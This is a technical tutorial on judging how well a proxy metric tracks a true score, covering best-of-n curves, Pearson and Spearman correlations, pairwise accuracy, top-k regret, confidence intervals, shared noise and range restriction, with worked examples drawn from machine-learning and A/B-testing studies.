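The best-of-n curve shows what a team gains by choosing the candidate with the highest proxy score, which a scatter plot doesn't show directly. For each value of n, the curve gives the average true gain of the run with the highest proxy gain among n runs drawn at random, without replacement, from the ten. The proxy has no influence at n = 1, so the curve starts at the average true gain of all ten runs, and at n = 10 it ends at the true gain of the run with the highest proxy gain overall.

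Nobody has to deal any cards, because a formula gives the exact average. Sort the M candidates by proxy score from lowest to highest, and let tᵢ be the true score of the i-th. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The i-th candidate is the favourite when the deal includes it and the other n − 1 cards all come from the i − 1 candidates below it. That happens in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(M, n) possible deals, so:

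expected true score of the favourite = Σᵢ [C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(M, n)] × tᵢ

For n = 2, there are 45 possible pairs of runs. The run with a proxy gain of 10 has the higher proxy gain in nine of them, the run with 9 in eight, and so on down to the lowest run, which has the higher gain in none. Multiplying each run's true gain by its number of pairs and adding the results gives 299. Dividing by 45 gives an average true gain of 6.64 for the run with the higher proxy gain.

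| Runs to choose from (n) | Average proxy gain of the favourite | Average true gain of the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 7.33 | 6.64 |
| 3 | 8.25 | 6.68 |
| 5 | 9.17 | 5.85 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 4.00 |

Choosing by the proxy from two or three runs adds more than a point to the true gain. With six or more runs, the one with the highest proxy gain is worse on average than a run picked at random, even though the proxy gain keeps rising. Since the true gains are also the numbers from 1 to 10, the middle column also shows the true gain that a perfect proxy would achieve, and the difference between the last two columns shows how much true gain is lost to the proxy's mistakes. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) provides this kind of ceiling for scores on any scale by replacing each score with its rank divided by M + 1. Without ties, the best of n then averages n/(n + 1).

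The curve began as a way to report how much tuning a result had needed. *Show Your Work* (2019) plotted the expected best validation score against the number of trials, and found several published comparisons in which the researchers would have reached a different conclusion with more or less computation. That version uses the same score for ranking and evaluation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) applies the two-score version, which it credits to Nakano and colleagues, to chatbot answers. A proxy reward model ranks the answers, and a "gold" reward model, standing in for the true score, evaluates the top-ranked one. The same pool of answers is used for every value of n.

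The original *Show Your Work* estimate in effect samples runs with replacement. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) prove in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this makes the expected best score too low on average. In one of their simulations, with 25 trials, the estimate ranked the weaker of two models higher when n was 20 or more. With separate proxy and true scores, the estimate can instead be too high. Ten draws with replacement from the ten-run example miss the run with the highest proxy score about a third of the time, so the estimate at n = 10 is 5.2 instead of 4, and the curve understates the drop in true score at the top.

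Even the correct formula relies heavily on the few candidates with the highest proxy scores. The winner's weight is n/M, so in the example it has half the weight at n = 5 and all of it at n = 10. If the winner's true gain had been 8 instead of 4, the curve would have been almost flat from n = 3 onwards, at just under 8. Error bars usually come from resampling the same candidates many times (the bootstrap), which doesn't capture this uncertainty well. Tang and colleagues found that with 50 trials, 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time by n = 20. It is safer to collect several times as many candidates as the largest n on the plot. A team with several complete searches can draw one curve for each and see how much they differ.

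A few details matter when a program computes the curve:

- The curve should rank candidates by the score that the team will actually use to choose. If the team picks winners from a single noisy measurement, ranking by a more precise one will make the choice look better than it is.
- Tied candidates should share their weights equally. Shah and Li warn that ordinary sorting otherwise favours whichever candidate comes later in the file, which matters on a leaderboard with many perfect scores.
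- If the team audited only a sample, each audited candidate keeps the weight for its rank in the full list, divided by the probability that the team would select it for audit. Candidates that were certain to be audited keep their ordinary weight.
- The binomial numbers become enormous in large pools. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) rearranges the formula to avoid computing them. An equivalent method starts with n/M for the top candidate and multiplies by (i − n)/(i − 1) to get from the weight at rank i to the weight just below it.

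The formula treats the candidates as interchangeable draws from one source. This is reasonable for separate runs with the same settings, but when agents build on each other's work, later candidates depend on earlier ones. The curve then describes how well selecting by proxy score works on the finished pool, and a search stopped after n attempts might have produced a different result.

### Which plot to draw

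A plot of both scores against optimisation effort shows how they change over time, which the scatter plot and the best-of-n curve do not. The effort may be training steps, hours of work or the number of methods tried.

| Plot | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter plot | Proxy gain | True gain | Do candidates with larger proxy gains have larger true gains? |
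| Best-of-n curve | Number of candidates to choose from | Average true score of the favourite | Does choosing by the proxy help, and does a wider choice help more? |
| Effort plot | Optimisation effort | Both scores | Is the true score still improving as the search continues? |

*cua-speedrun* (2026) gives an example of the effort plot. A coding agent looked for ways to select 32 of 107 computer tasks so that an AI model's results on the 32 would predict its score on all 107. The agent had results from six models and saw only its average prediction error on those. Over 34 methods, that error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh model, which the agent never saw, went from 3.90 to 4.00. On the plot, the six-model line drops almost to zero and the seventh model's line stays level, so the search had stopped producing anything useful for a new model. With only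 one unseen model, though, the level line may partly reflect quirks of that model.

On an effort plot, the true-score line should show the true score of whichever candidate has the best proxy score so far. A line showing the best true score so far would never fall, and it would represent selecting candidates by true score, which the team can't do in practice.

When scores are noisy, a single drop in the true score is weak evidence of over-optimisation, but a decline that lasts for several measurements and exceeds the error bars is much stronger evidence. Wahi cites work by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true score can follow the familiar pattern of rising and then falling, but can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

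Almost anything that grows during a search will appear to track the score, so two lines that rise together on an effort plot don't establish that the proxy separates good candidates from bad ones. Chen and colleagues found that their agents' methods became more complicated over time on all ten alignment failures, while the best scores also rose. When they compared methods proposed at the same point in a run, the correlation between complexity and score shrank towards zero. A team can check its own proxy the same way by colouring each point in the scatter plot according to when the candidate appeared. If the upward trend shows up between early and late candidates but not among candidates from the same point in a run, the passage of time may be producing it.

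## Which statistic answers the question you have?

A team that has proxy gains and true gains for many runs can summarise them in several ways, and different summaries can point to opposite decisions. In the ten-run example from the previous section, the true gains, in order of rising proxy gain, were 1, 3, 2, 5, 6, 9, 10, 8, 7 and 4. The usual statistics for those runs are:

| Statistic | Value | Decision it serves |
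|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.62 | Whether to predict true gains from proxy gains with a straight line |
| Regression slope | 0.62 true points per proxy point | Whether a further gain on the proxy is worth its cost |
| Spearman correlation | 0.62 | Whether to trust the proxy's order across the whole range |
| Kendall's tau | 0.47 | Which of two candidates to keep, on a scale from −1 to 1 |
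| Pairwise accuracy | 33 of 45 pairs (73%) | Which of two candidates to keep, as a percentage |
| Spearman among the top five | −0.9 | Whether to use the proxy to choose among good candidates |
| Top-1 regret | 6 | Whether to use the proxy's favourite without an audit |
| Top-3 regret | 2 | Whether it is enough to audit a shortlist of three |

The first five rows make this a fairly good proxy. The last three show that it is a bad way to pick a winner.

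### Pearson, Spearman and the slope

The Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves. If x is a run's proxy gain, y its true gain, and x̄ and ȳ the averages, then:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

In the example, the numerator is 51.5 and both sums of squares under the root are 82.5, so r = 51.5/82.5 = 0.62. The slope divides the same 51.5 by the proxy's sum of squares alone, and it equals r here only because both sets of gains are the numbers from 1 to 10.

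The slope helps a team decide whether to keep optimising, but it averages over the whole range. The fitted line predicts a true gain of 8.3 for the run with the highest proxy gain, but that run's true gain was 4.

The Spearman correlation replaces every score with its rank. With no ties, and with d for the difference between a run's two ranks, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

The squared rank differences add up to 62, which gives a Spearman correlation of 1 − 372/990 = 0.62. The winner ranks first on the proxy and seventh on the true score, so it contributes 36 of the 62. Without it, the correlation across the other nine runs would be 0.83.

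Pearson and Spearman agree here because the gains are already ranks, but they can differ a lot on real scores. If the winner had a proxy gain of 30 instead of 10, the order would be the same and Spearman would stay at 0.62, but Pearson would fall to 0.09 because one distant point would dominate the calculation. Spearman is safer when a team only cares about the order, or when the proxy's units have no fixed meaning.

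### Counting pairs

Most decisions compare one candidate with another, and a correlation of 0.62 doesn't show how often such a comparison comes out right. Pairwise accuracy does:

pairwise accuracy = pairs that both scores put in the same order / all pairs

Ten runs make 45 pairs, and the proxy orders 33 of them correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 33/45. A proxy with no information would get about half right. Kendall's tau is the number of correct pairs minus the number of wrong pairs, divided by the total, which here is (33 − 12)/45 = 0.47. Without ties, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so either can be calculated from the other.

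Researchers in machine translation adopted pairwise accuracy because they use automatic metrics, in place of human judges, to decide which of two translation systems is better. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) repeats the complaint that Pearson's r is hard to interpret and doesn't reflect this use. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021) proposed counting the pairs of systems that a metric ranks correctly, with human rankings as the true score. It also computed the accuracy without the pairs that human judges could not tell apart, since a metric can't be expected to get those right.

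Dropping close pairs requires a cut-off. *Soft* pairwise accuracy avoids one by comparing how confident the two scores are. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) introduced this version, and the organisers of the main annual competition for translation metrics adopted it the same year. As *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) describes it, each score yields a p-value for the claim that one system beats the other. The credit for the pair is then:

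credit = 1 − |p-value from the true score − p-value from the proxy|

If the audit gives 0.45 and the proxy gives 0.55, they rank the candidates in opposite orders, but the pair still scores 0.9 because both show little difference between the candidates. If the audit gives 0.02 and the proxy gives 0.40, the order is the same, but the pair scores only 0.62 because the proxy missed a clear difference.

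Pairwise accuracy also shares a weakness with the correlations because it averages over easy and hard comparisons. You can see this by splitting the ten runs into the five with the smallest proxy gains and the five with the largest.

| Pairs | Correctly ordered |
|---|---|
| Both runs in the lower five | 9 of 10 |
| One run from each half | 23 of 25 |
| Both runs in the upper five | 1 of 10 |

The proxy separates weak runs from strong ones very well, but it almost always puts pairs of strong runs in the wrong order, and a team usually makes its final choice among the top five. A low correlation among top runs needs careful interpretation, because looking at only part of the range also changes the correlation (range restriction). But if the proxy were unrelated to the true score among these runs, it would order about half the pairs correctly, rather than one in ten.

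### Pairwise accuracy in choosing training data

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used pairwise accuracy to test a common way of choosing training data for a large language model. Developers train small models on each candidate text collection and pick the collection whose small model does best. They had usually defended this practice by pointing to only one good large model, trained on the winning collection. Magnusson and colleagues instead trained models on all 25 collections they compared, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and with three random seeds, for 1,050 models in total.

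The true score was the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter models, averaged over ten multiple-choice tests and three seeds. The ranking of models with 150 million parameters put about 80% of pairs in the right order. Eight methods that extrapolated a trend from several small model sizes did no better for the same amount of computation.

The average hides large differences between tests. Results from very small models could predict the order on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions beat chance only when they came from partly trained versions of the large models themselves.

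Magnusson and colleagues trace much of the difference to noise and spread. A small model can order two collections only if the gap between them exceeds the variation from one training run to the next. Changing how the team scores the same small model can therefore produce a better proxy. On two coding tests, the share of correct answers predicted the order no better than chance. Using the probability the model assigned to the correct answer instead raised pairwise accuracy to about 80%. The same change did not help on two maths tests.

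A pairwise accuracy of 80% is useful for choosing between two collections, but it isn't enough for choosing the best of 25, because it doesn't show where the errors are. Twenty-five collections form 300 pairs, so about 60 are wrong. A proxy could rank the worst collection first, order the other 24 perfectly, and make only 24 errors. Its pairwise accuracy would be 92% and its Spearman correlation 0.77, but anyone who chose its top-ranked collection would train the large model on the worst data available.

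### Regret

Top-k regret measures the cost of relying on the proxy for a shortlist. The team takes the k candidates with the highest proxy scores, audits them, and uses the best. The regret is what it loses by not having audited the rest:

top-k regret = best true score of all candidates − best true score among the proxy's top k

In the ten-run example, the best true gain is 10. The last column gives the average regret if the team had picked its shortlist at random.

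| Shortlist (k) | Best true gain on it | Regret | Regret of a random shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 1.2 |

Shortlists of one, two or three runs are worse when chosen by the proxy than when chosen at random, but the proxy's shortlist of four includes the best run. A team that can run four audits should therefore use this proxy to draw up the shortlist and the audits to choose from it. The random column is needed for comparison because regret shrinks as k grows even when the proxy is useless, so a small regret alone doesn't show that the proxy helps.

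A proxy with a much weaker correlation can still save audits. Suppose another proxy ranks the three worst of the ten runs lowest, in the right order, but ranks the other seven exactly backwards. Its Spearman correlation is 0.32, and it orders 24 of 45 pairs correctly, barely better than chance. Its top-1 regret is also 6. But discarding its three lowest-ranked runs raises the average true gain of the rest from 5.5 to 7 and keeps the best run. The team could then limit its audits to the remaining seven.

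The winner's curse inflates the best true score measured in the pool, so regret is probably too high when audits are noisy. A fresh audit of the apparent best candidate corrects this. Regret also depends on only two candidates in each pool, the best overall and the best on the shortlist, so an estimate from a single pool is very unstable. Repeating the whole exercise with new pools helps.

### Two studies that measured both

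In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) trained 48 small neural networks with different settings, then compared ways of choosing one. They repeated this 20 to 30 times for each of their biology tasks, such as predicting a drug's effect or how well a protein variant works. The true score was the error on "deployment" data that differed from the training data, for instance because it contained new types of molecule.

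The ordinary proxy was error on validation data, which the researchers held back from training. They also tested a signal computed from how strongly each network's units respond to training examples. On most tasks, networks with a lower signal had a smaller *generalisation gap*, the difference between deployment error and training error. The researchers expected the signal to help most where validation data no longer ranked the networks correctly.

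The table gives results for three tasks after the researchers removed networks with mostly inactive units. Errors are medians over the repetitions. The correlation is Spearman's, adjusted for the networks' size and learning rate.

| Task | Correlation of signal with gap | Error of the signal's pick | Error of validation's pick | Error of a random pick | Lowest error in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
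| Lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat) | 0.23 | 0.506 | 0.495 | 0.535 | 0.477 |
| Amylase (an enzyme) | 0.56 | 2.12 | 2.58 | 2.51 | 1.47 |
| Hydrophobic Core (protein variants) | −0.30 | 22.81 | 22.92 | 23.05 | 20.58 |

On lipophilicity, validation ranked the networks well. The Spearman correlation between validation and deployment error was 0.72, and choosing by validation achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement over a random choice. On Hydrophobic Core, the correlation was −0.10 and choosing by validation achieved about a twentieth of the possible improvement. The signal did little better on that dataset. Before inactive networks were removed, combining the signal with validation led to a worse choice than validation alone in 22 of 30 repetitions, and combining them still did harm after the removal.

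A proxy that correlates with the gap may not predict deployment error, which is training error plus the gap. Suppose network A has a training error of 1.0 and a gap of 0.5, while network B has a training error of 0.4 and a gap of 0.8. A proxy that predicted the gap perfectly would favor A, but B has the lower deployment error, 1.2 against 1.5. To choose the better network, the team needs to know how well its proxy correlates with deployment error.

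The amylase results show that regret can also mislead, because it is only as informative as the true score used to compute it. Before the researchers removed inactive networks, the signal beat validation in all 20 repetitions. Its picks had a median error of 1.145, almost equal to the lowest in the pool, 1.13, so the regret was close to zero. But in the chosen networks, typically about 99.8% of the units never responded, and the networks predicted nearly the same value for every variant. Such predictions have a low average error on this task but are useless for finding better enzymes.

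The other study, *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), used top-k regret by name. It compared 23 recipes for training data, using small models of 70 to 125 million parameters as the proxy. The true score was the loss (prediction error) of a model with up to 1 billion parameters, with training settings tuned separately for each recipe. This is a stricter comparison than in *DataDecide*, where every collection shared one set of training settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues argue that a ranking obtained with shared settings may hold only for those settings. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

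With the usual learning rates, the Spearman correlation between small and large models stayed below 0.75, and the top-k regret could exceed 0.25 in validation loss when k was small. If the loss is in the usual natural-log units, a model whose loss is 0.25 higher gives the correct next token about 22% less probability on average. Training the small models with much lower learning rates raised the correlation above 0.92 for all three kinds of small model and brought the regret close to zero.

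Correlation and regret therefore improved together in this study, unlike in the ten-run example. Regret was still worth reporting, because you can't tell from a correlation of 0.7 whether the regret is 0.01 or 0.25.

Wang, Wu and colleagues explain the effect of the learning rate by approximating the change in validation loss after one training step as −ηa + η²b/2, where η is the learning rate. Here a measures how well the training text pushes the model in the direction that lowers validation loss, and b measures how much the loss curves along that step. At a tiny η, only a matters, and the recipes keep their order. At a larger η, a recipe with a high a and a high b can fall behind one for which both are lower, although the data haven't changed. In their example, a small increase in the learning rate reversed the order of two versions of the same web-text collection.

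### How uncertain is a correlation from ten runs?

Every statistic so far describes the runs that the team happened to have. To estimate what another set of runs would show, the usual tool for a Pearson correlation is Fisher's interval. It takes three steps:

1. Stretch the correlation onto a scale without limits: z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)].
2. Add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of independent runs.
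3. Convert both ends back: r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1).

For r = 0.62 and n = 10, z is 0.73 and the margin is 1.96/√7 = 0.74. The interval for z runs from −0.01 to 1.47, which converts back to correlations from −0.01 to 0.90. So a correlation of 0.62 across ten runs is compatible with no relationship and with a very close one. The 95% interval for the slope is similarly wide, from about −0.01 to 1.26.

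| Independent runs | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.62 |
|---|---|
| 4 | −0.84 to 0.99 |
| 10 | −0.01 to 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.34 to 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.49 to 0.73 |

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that the scores roughly follow bell curves. The trend across the ten runs bends downwards at the top, so their interval is only a rough guide. For a Spearman correlation, the true interval is somewhat wider than the one the formula gives.

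Counting pairs can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If the 45 pairs were independent coin tosses, a worthless proxy would get 33 or more right only about once in 800 tries. But the pairs share ten runs, and one misplaced run makes several pairs wrong, so a proxy that ordered the runs at random would get 33 or more right about once in 28 tries. Likewise, the 253 pairs among Wang, Wu and colleagues' 23 recipes contain at most the information in 23 recipes.

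### Checkpoints are not runs

This distinction matters a great deal in a table from *InferenceEvolve* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2026). Their system uses language models to write and revise programs that estimate the effect of a treatment, such as a job training programme. Scoring such a program exactly requires knowing what would have happened to each person without the treatment, which researchers know only in simulated data. For real data, *InferenceEvolve* builds proxy scores from what can be observed, and it compares those proxies with the true scores on four simulated benchmarks.

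The correlations come from their validation table, and Fisher's formula gives the intervals.

| Benchmark | Correlation | Number of points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP (infant health) | 0.97 | 4 final runs | 0.13 to 0.999 |
| LaLonde (job training) | 0.77 | 4 final runs | −0.74 to 0.99 |
| ACIC 2016 | 0.50 | 3 final runs | none |
| ACIC 2022 (health policy) | 0.99 | 76 checkpoint re-evaluations | 0.98 to 0.99 if independent |

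For IHDP, z is 2.09 and the margin is 1.96/√1, so the ends of the interval are 0.13 and 4.05 before conversion. The interval barely excludes zero, so an observed correlation of 0.97 is compatible with quite a weak true one. With three runs, the formula divides by zero and gives no interval. The article's main text reports 0.97, 0.77 and 0.50 without the number of runs, so a reader could easily take 0.97 for strong evidence.

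The results of searches guided by these proxies are more informative. On ACIC 2016, despite the positive correlation, none of the proxy-guided runs beat the best standard method at estimating individual effects. On IHDP, 83% of the proxy-guided runs did, and the best one had a lower error than any run guided by the true score.

The 76 points in the last row are checkpoints, or programs saved at intermediate stages of runs, so the row is less certain than the number of points makes it look. Successive checkpoints of one run are versions of the same program and often differ so slightly that scoring another one adds almost no evidence. In the main ACIC 2022 experiments, the typical run had reached 90% of its final search score by iteration 16 of 100.

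Checkpoints from the same run also share a trend. In the ACIC 2022 run that Wang, Zhao and Chen trace in detail, the true score is coverage, which is how often the program's 90% intervals contain the right answer. Coverage was 0.40 at the start, 0.95 at iteration 22 and 0.90 at iteration 88. Any proxy that rose over the same period would appear to track coverage, as it would on an effort plot.

This row also differs from the others in reporting a Spearman correlation between one component of the proxy and coverage, while they report Pearson correlations between combined scores. This correlation is good evidence that the component tracks coverage as programs change. Even if the 76 checkpoints carried only as much information as six independent runs, the interval would still be about 0.91 to 0.999. But the p-value in the table, 1.3 × 10⁻⁶⁷, is valid only if the checkpoints are independent.

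A rough formula shows how much repeated measurements within runs are worth. With m checkpoints per run:

effective number = total checkpoints / [1 + (m − 1) × proxy similarity × true similarity]

Each similarity is the correlation between the scores of two checkpoints from the same run. Suppose a team has ten runs with 20 checkpoints each, and both similarities are 0.9. The 200 checkpoints then give about as much information as 12 independent points. For a correlation of 0.62, the confidence interval is roughly 0.08 to 0.88. If the team wrongly used n = 200, it would be 0.53 to 0.70.

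### Resampling whole runs

A team can avoid estimating those similarities by using the bootstrap on whole runs. This also works for statistics that have no simple formula for their uncertainty:

1. Draw as many runs as the study has, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each run drawn, include all its checkpoints or candidates together.
3. Compute the statistic on the resulting set.
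4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Drawing individual checkpoints instead of whole runs would again treat the checkpoints as independent. If each run produces one candidate, as in the ten-run example, the two procedures are the same. Resampling can't make up for a lack of runs. Four runs allow only 35 different sets, four of which consist of a single run repeated, and an interval based on so few possibilities is unreliable.

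What counts as a run depends on what the candidates share. In Nagarsekar and colleagues' study, each repetition had its own pool of 48 networks, and they resampled the repetitions 4,000 times. They warn against pooling results from different search methods within a repetition, because those methods used the same data split and starting seed.

Wang, Wu and colleagues resampled the three training seeds for each recipe but kept the 23 recipes fixed. Their intervals therefore measure how much the result depends on the seeds, but not how much it would change with other recipes, which a team with new data needs to know. If the recipes were independent, Fisher's formula would give an interval of about 0.5 to 0.9 for a correlation of 0.75. The real uncertainty is probably greater because the recipes come in families: ten are variations on one collection, six mix the same two sources in different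 proportions, and four are versions of another collection with different rules for removing repetitive text.

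## What makes the correlation look stronger or weaker than it is?

Collecting more runs narrows the interval around a correlation, but the interval can narrow around the wrong value. Ordinary measurement noise makes a correlation too weak however many runs a team has, and noise that affects both scores can produce a correlation where there is no real relationship. The correlation also depends on how widely the candidates vary, on one or two extreme candidates, and on whether the team mixed groups it should have compared separately.

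### Noise in each score

Random noise weakens a correlation because it moves the points on the chart in directions that have nothing to do with quality. If the noise in one score is independent of the noise in the other:

observed correlation = real correlation × √(proxy reliability × true-score reliability)

Reliability is the share of a score's variance that comes from real differences between candidates. If the real correlation is 0.9 and the two scores have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the observed correlation is 0.9 × √(0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.58. A team that saw 0.58 might abandon a proxy that tracks the true score closely.

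Dividing the observed correlation by the same square root recovers the 0.9. This is Spearman's 1904 correction for attenuation. But a team that will keep choosing candidates by the noisy proxy score should correct only for noise in the true score, because noise in the proxy will still affect its choices. The corrected correlation is then 0.58/√0.7, or about 0.70. When the true score is regressed on the proxy, noise in the proxy multiplies the slope by the proxy's reliability, while independent noise in the true score leaves the slope correct on average.

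The correction becomes unstable when the true score is very noisy. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) studied 262 A/B tests from one consumer platform, with a median of 2.25 million customers per group. The true score was profit during the experiment and the four weeks after it. Even with so many customers, the measured effects on profit had a reliability of only 0.104, compared with a median of 0.759 for the 69 candidate proxies. If the noise in the two measurements were independent, a perfect proxy with that median reliability would show a correlation of only 0.28 with profit.

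To correct for this, Provenzano split each experiment's customers into random halves and used the halves as two independent measurements. For 16 of the 69 proxies, the corrected correlation was above 1, which is impossible for a real correlation, and the highest was 1.43. Provenzano therefore used the corrected values only to rank the proxies.

It is better to reduce the noise before computing anything. Averaging k independent measurements of each candidate raises the reliability:

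reliability of the average = k × reliability / [1 + (k − 1) × reliability]

If the team in the example ran its audit four times, the true score's reliability would rise from 0.7 to 0.90, and the observed correlation would rise from 0.58 to 0.66. The rest of the shortfall comes from the proxy.

### Noise that both scores share

An A/B test usually measures the proxy and the north star on the same customers. Suppose the group that gets a new version happens to include more enthusiastic customers. They will use the product more this week and cancel less often later, so both metrics will appear to improve even if the new version makes no difference. Over many experiments, this luck lines up the points on the chart:

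observed covariance = covariance of the real effects + covariance of the errors

Covariance is the average product of two scores' distances from their means. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation, so the same equation can be written with correlations, where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities:

observed r = real r × √(R₁ × R₂) + error r × √[(1 − R₁) × (1 − R₂)]

Even when the real effects are unrelated, the observed correlation is 0.4 if both reliabilities are 0.5 and the errors have a correlation of 0.8. With noisier measurements, even the sign can be wrong. A real correlation of −0.5 appears as +0.38 if both reliabilities are 0.2 and the errors have a correlation of 0.6.

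A team testing training methods for language models can overestimate the correlation if it runs the benchmark and the audit on the same trained model, because a lucky random seed can raise both scores. That luck counts as noise if the team plans to train again. A judge model that grades both tests can also create a false correlation by favouring one writing style. Repeating the tests with the same judge won't remove that error, but using a different judge for the audit might.

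In *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024) at Netflix showed that adding experiments does not remove the shared error, because its size depends on the number of users in each experiment. This error can make the result misleading. For example, people who click more may also buy more, which gives the errors in the two metrics a positive correlation, but making headlines more like clickbait can raise clicks and reduce purchases.

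Bibaut and colleagues compared a short-term metric with a long-term one over 96 pairs of treatment and control groups. They cut each experiment down to 15 million users, then to 1 million, and fitted a line to the measured effects each time. The slope was about 50% steeper with 1 million users, although the real effects were the same. Independent noise in the two metrics would have flattened the line, so noise shared by both metrics must have more than cancelled this flattening.

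Their correction estimates how the two metrics vary together from user to user, scales this by the size of the experiments and subtracts it. In the Netflix data, it typically reduced the bias by about 63%. The real effects are unknown, so the researchers measured the bias against the corrected result from the full-sized experiments. This reduction is therefore evidence that the correction gives more consistent answers at different sample sizes, but it doesn't establish that the answers are right.

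A team can also avoid the subtraction by splitting each experiment's users into two groups. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) uses one group to decide which version to launch and the other to measure that version's effect on the north star. The errors in the two groups are independent, so noise shared by the proxy and the north star doesn't make the proxy look better than it is. However, each decision uses slightly less data than it would in practice.

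### When removing shared noise makes the ranking worse

A company with many possible proxies may care less about each one's exact correlation than about which is best. Provenzano argues that removing the shared noise can make this choice worse, and illustrates the argument with two proxies:

| Proxy | Real covariance | Error covariance | Observed covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
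| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Proxy A is better and ranks first with or without the correction, but the correction shrinks its lead from 0.8 to 0.2. The uncertainty from having a limited number of experiments stays about the same, because the correction subtracts a quantity that is already estimated precisely from millions of customers. The company would therefore need 16 times as many experiments to be as confident in the corrected order as in the uncorrected one.

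The example depends on the better proxy also having the larger error covariance. Provenzano found this pattern in the 262 experiments. Proxies that scored higher on the split-half measure of quality also tended to have errors that were more correlated with the north star (rank correlation 0.65). However, 55 of the 69 proxies were combinations of the same 14 basic metrics. Among those 14 alone, the rank correlation was 0.50, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.90.

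Provenzano then simulated archives with similar statistics, in which the right order of the proxies was known. This table gives the share of pairs that each method ordered correctly:

| Method | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Correct for the proxy's own noise, keep the shared noise | 85% |
| No correction | 82% |
| Slope with Bibaut and colleagues' correction | 73% |
| Provenzano's score, which also removes all the shared noise | 64% |

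When Provenzano set the shared noise to zero in the simulation, the uncorrected method dropped to 60%, and all but one of the corrections did better. On real experiments not used in the ranking, the order of the methods was nearly the same as in the simulation, but none of the differences from the uncorrected method was statistically significant.

The case for the correction is stronger when the north star is measured more reliably or the company has more experiments. In the simulations, the corrected slope beat the uncorrected method with 262 experiments when the north star's reliability was 0.60. At a reliability of 0.37 it took 1,000 experiments, and at 0.10 even 1,000 weren't enough. With clickbait, the shared noise would also make the wrong proxy look better. All of Provenzano's real data comes from one platform, so it is unclear how often other companies would find the same pattern.

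These results don't justify leaving shared noise in an estimate of how well a single proxy works. A team with one proxy has nothing to rank, and shared noise can make that proxy look correlated with the true score when it isn't. In Provenzano's own tests, using the same customers for both the decisions and the measured benefits inflated the score for the uncorrected ranking from 0.249 to 0.562.

### A narrow range of scores

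Suppose the true score rises steadily with the proxy, and candidates scatter around that line by about the same amount everywhere. If a team looks only at candidates with similar proxy scores, the line has little room to rise, and most of the variation it sees is scatter. This is range restriction. If u is the proxy's standard deviation in the narrow group divided by its standard deviation in the full group, then:

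correlation in the narrow group = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

A correlation of 0.8 falls to about 0.37 when the proxy's spread shrinks to 30% of its original size. The relationship itself hasn't changed.

The correlation looks weaker among the top candidates on a leaderboard because their scores usually fall in a narrow range. If the scores of 150 candidates follow a bell curve, the spread among the top ten is about 39% of the full spread. A proxy with an overall correlation of 0.8 would then have a correlation of about 0.46 among the top ten, and with so few candidates, chance would make the measured correlation negative about one time in ten. If the relationship looks flat at the top, the proxy offers little help in choosing among those ten, and the team needs audits to separate them, but this doesn't show that the proxy has stopped working.

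The slope is a better test than the correlation of whether the relationship has changed, because selecting candidates by their proxy scores makes the slope less certain but doesn't change it on average. In the ten-run example from the previous sections, the slope is 0.62 over all ten runs and −1.3 over the top five. The formula predicts a correlation of about 0.37 for those five, but it is actually −0.89. Range restriction can weaken a positive correlation but can't reverse it, so the reversal must come from either a real decline or chance, and chance is hard to rule out with five runs.

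In 2019, the organisers of WMT, an annual machine translation competition, found that automatic metrics agreed well with human ratings across all the competing systems. As they narrowed the comparison to the best four systems, agreement fell towards zero or below for seven of 18 language pairs. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) tested whether the metrics were failing on good systems in particular. They ranked the systems by human rating and computed the correlation for every group of four or eight adjacent systems.

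The correlations were unstable throughout the ranking and did not consistently decline towards the top. For German–English, BLEU, a widely used metric that counts matching word sequences, had a correlation of 1 with human ratings for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four, even though the two groups share three systems. Mathur and colleagues concluded that a typical competition, with 10 to 15 systems per language pair, was too small to show whether metrics become less reliable as translations improve.

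Comparing several proxies on the same narrow group can still be useful. *In the Blind* (2026) used only the translation that human judges had rated best for each paragraph. CometKiwi and xCOMET had correlations of 0.07 and 0.17 with the human ratings, while MetricX had 0.50. MetricX also agreed best with human judges when whole systems from the full range were compared.

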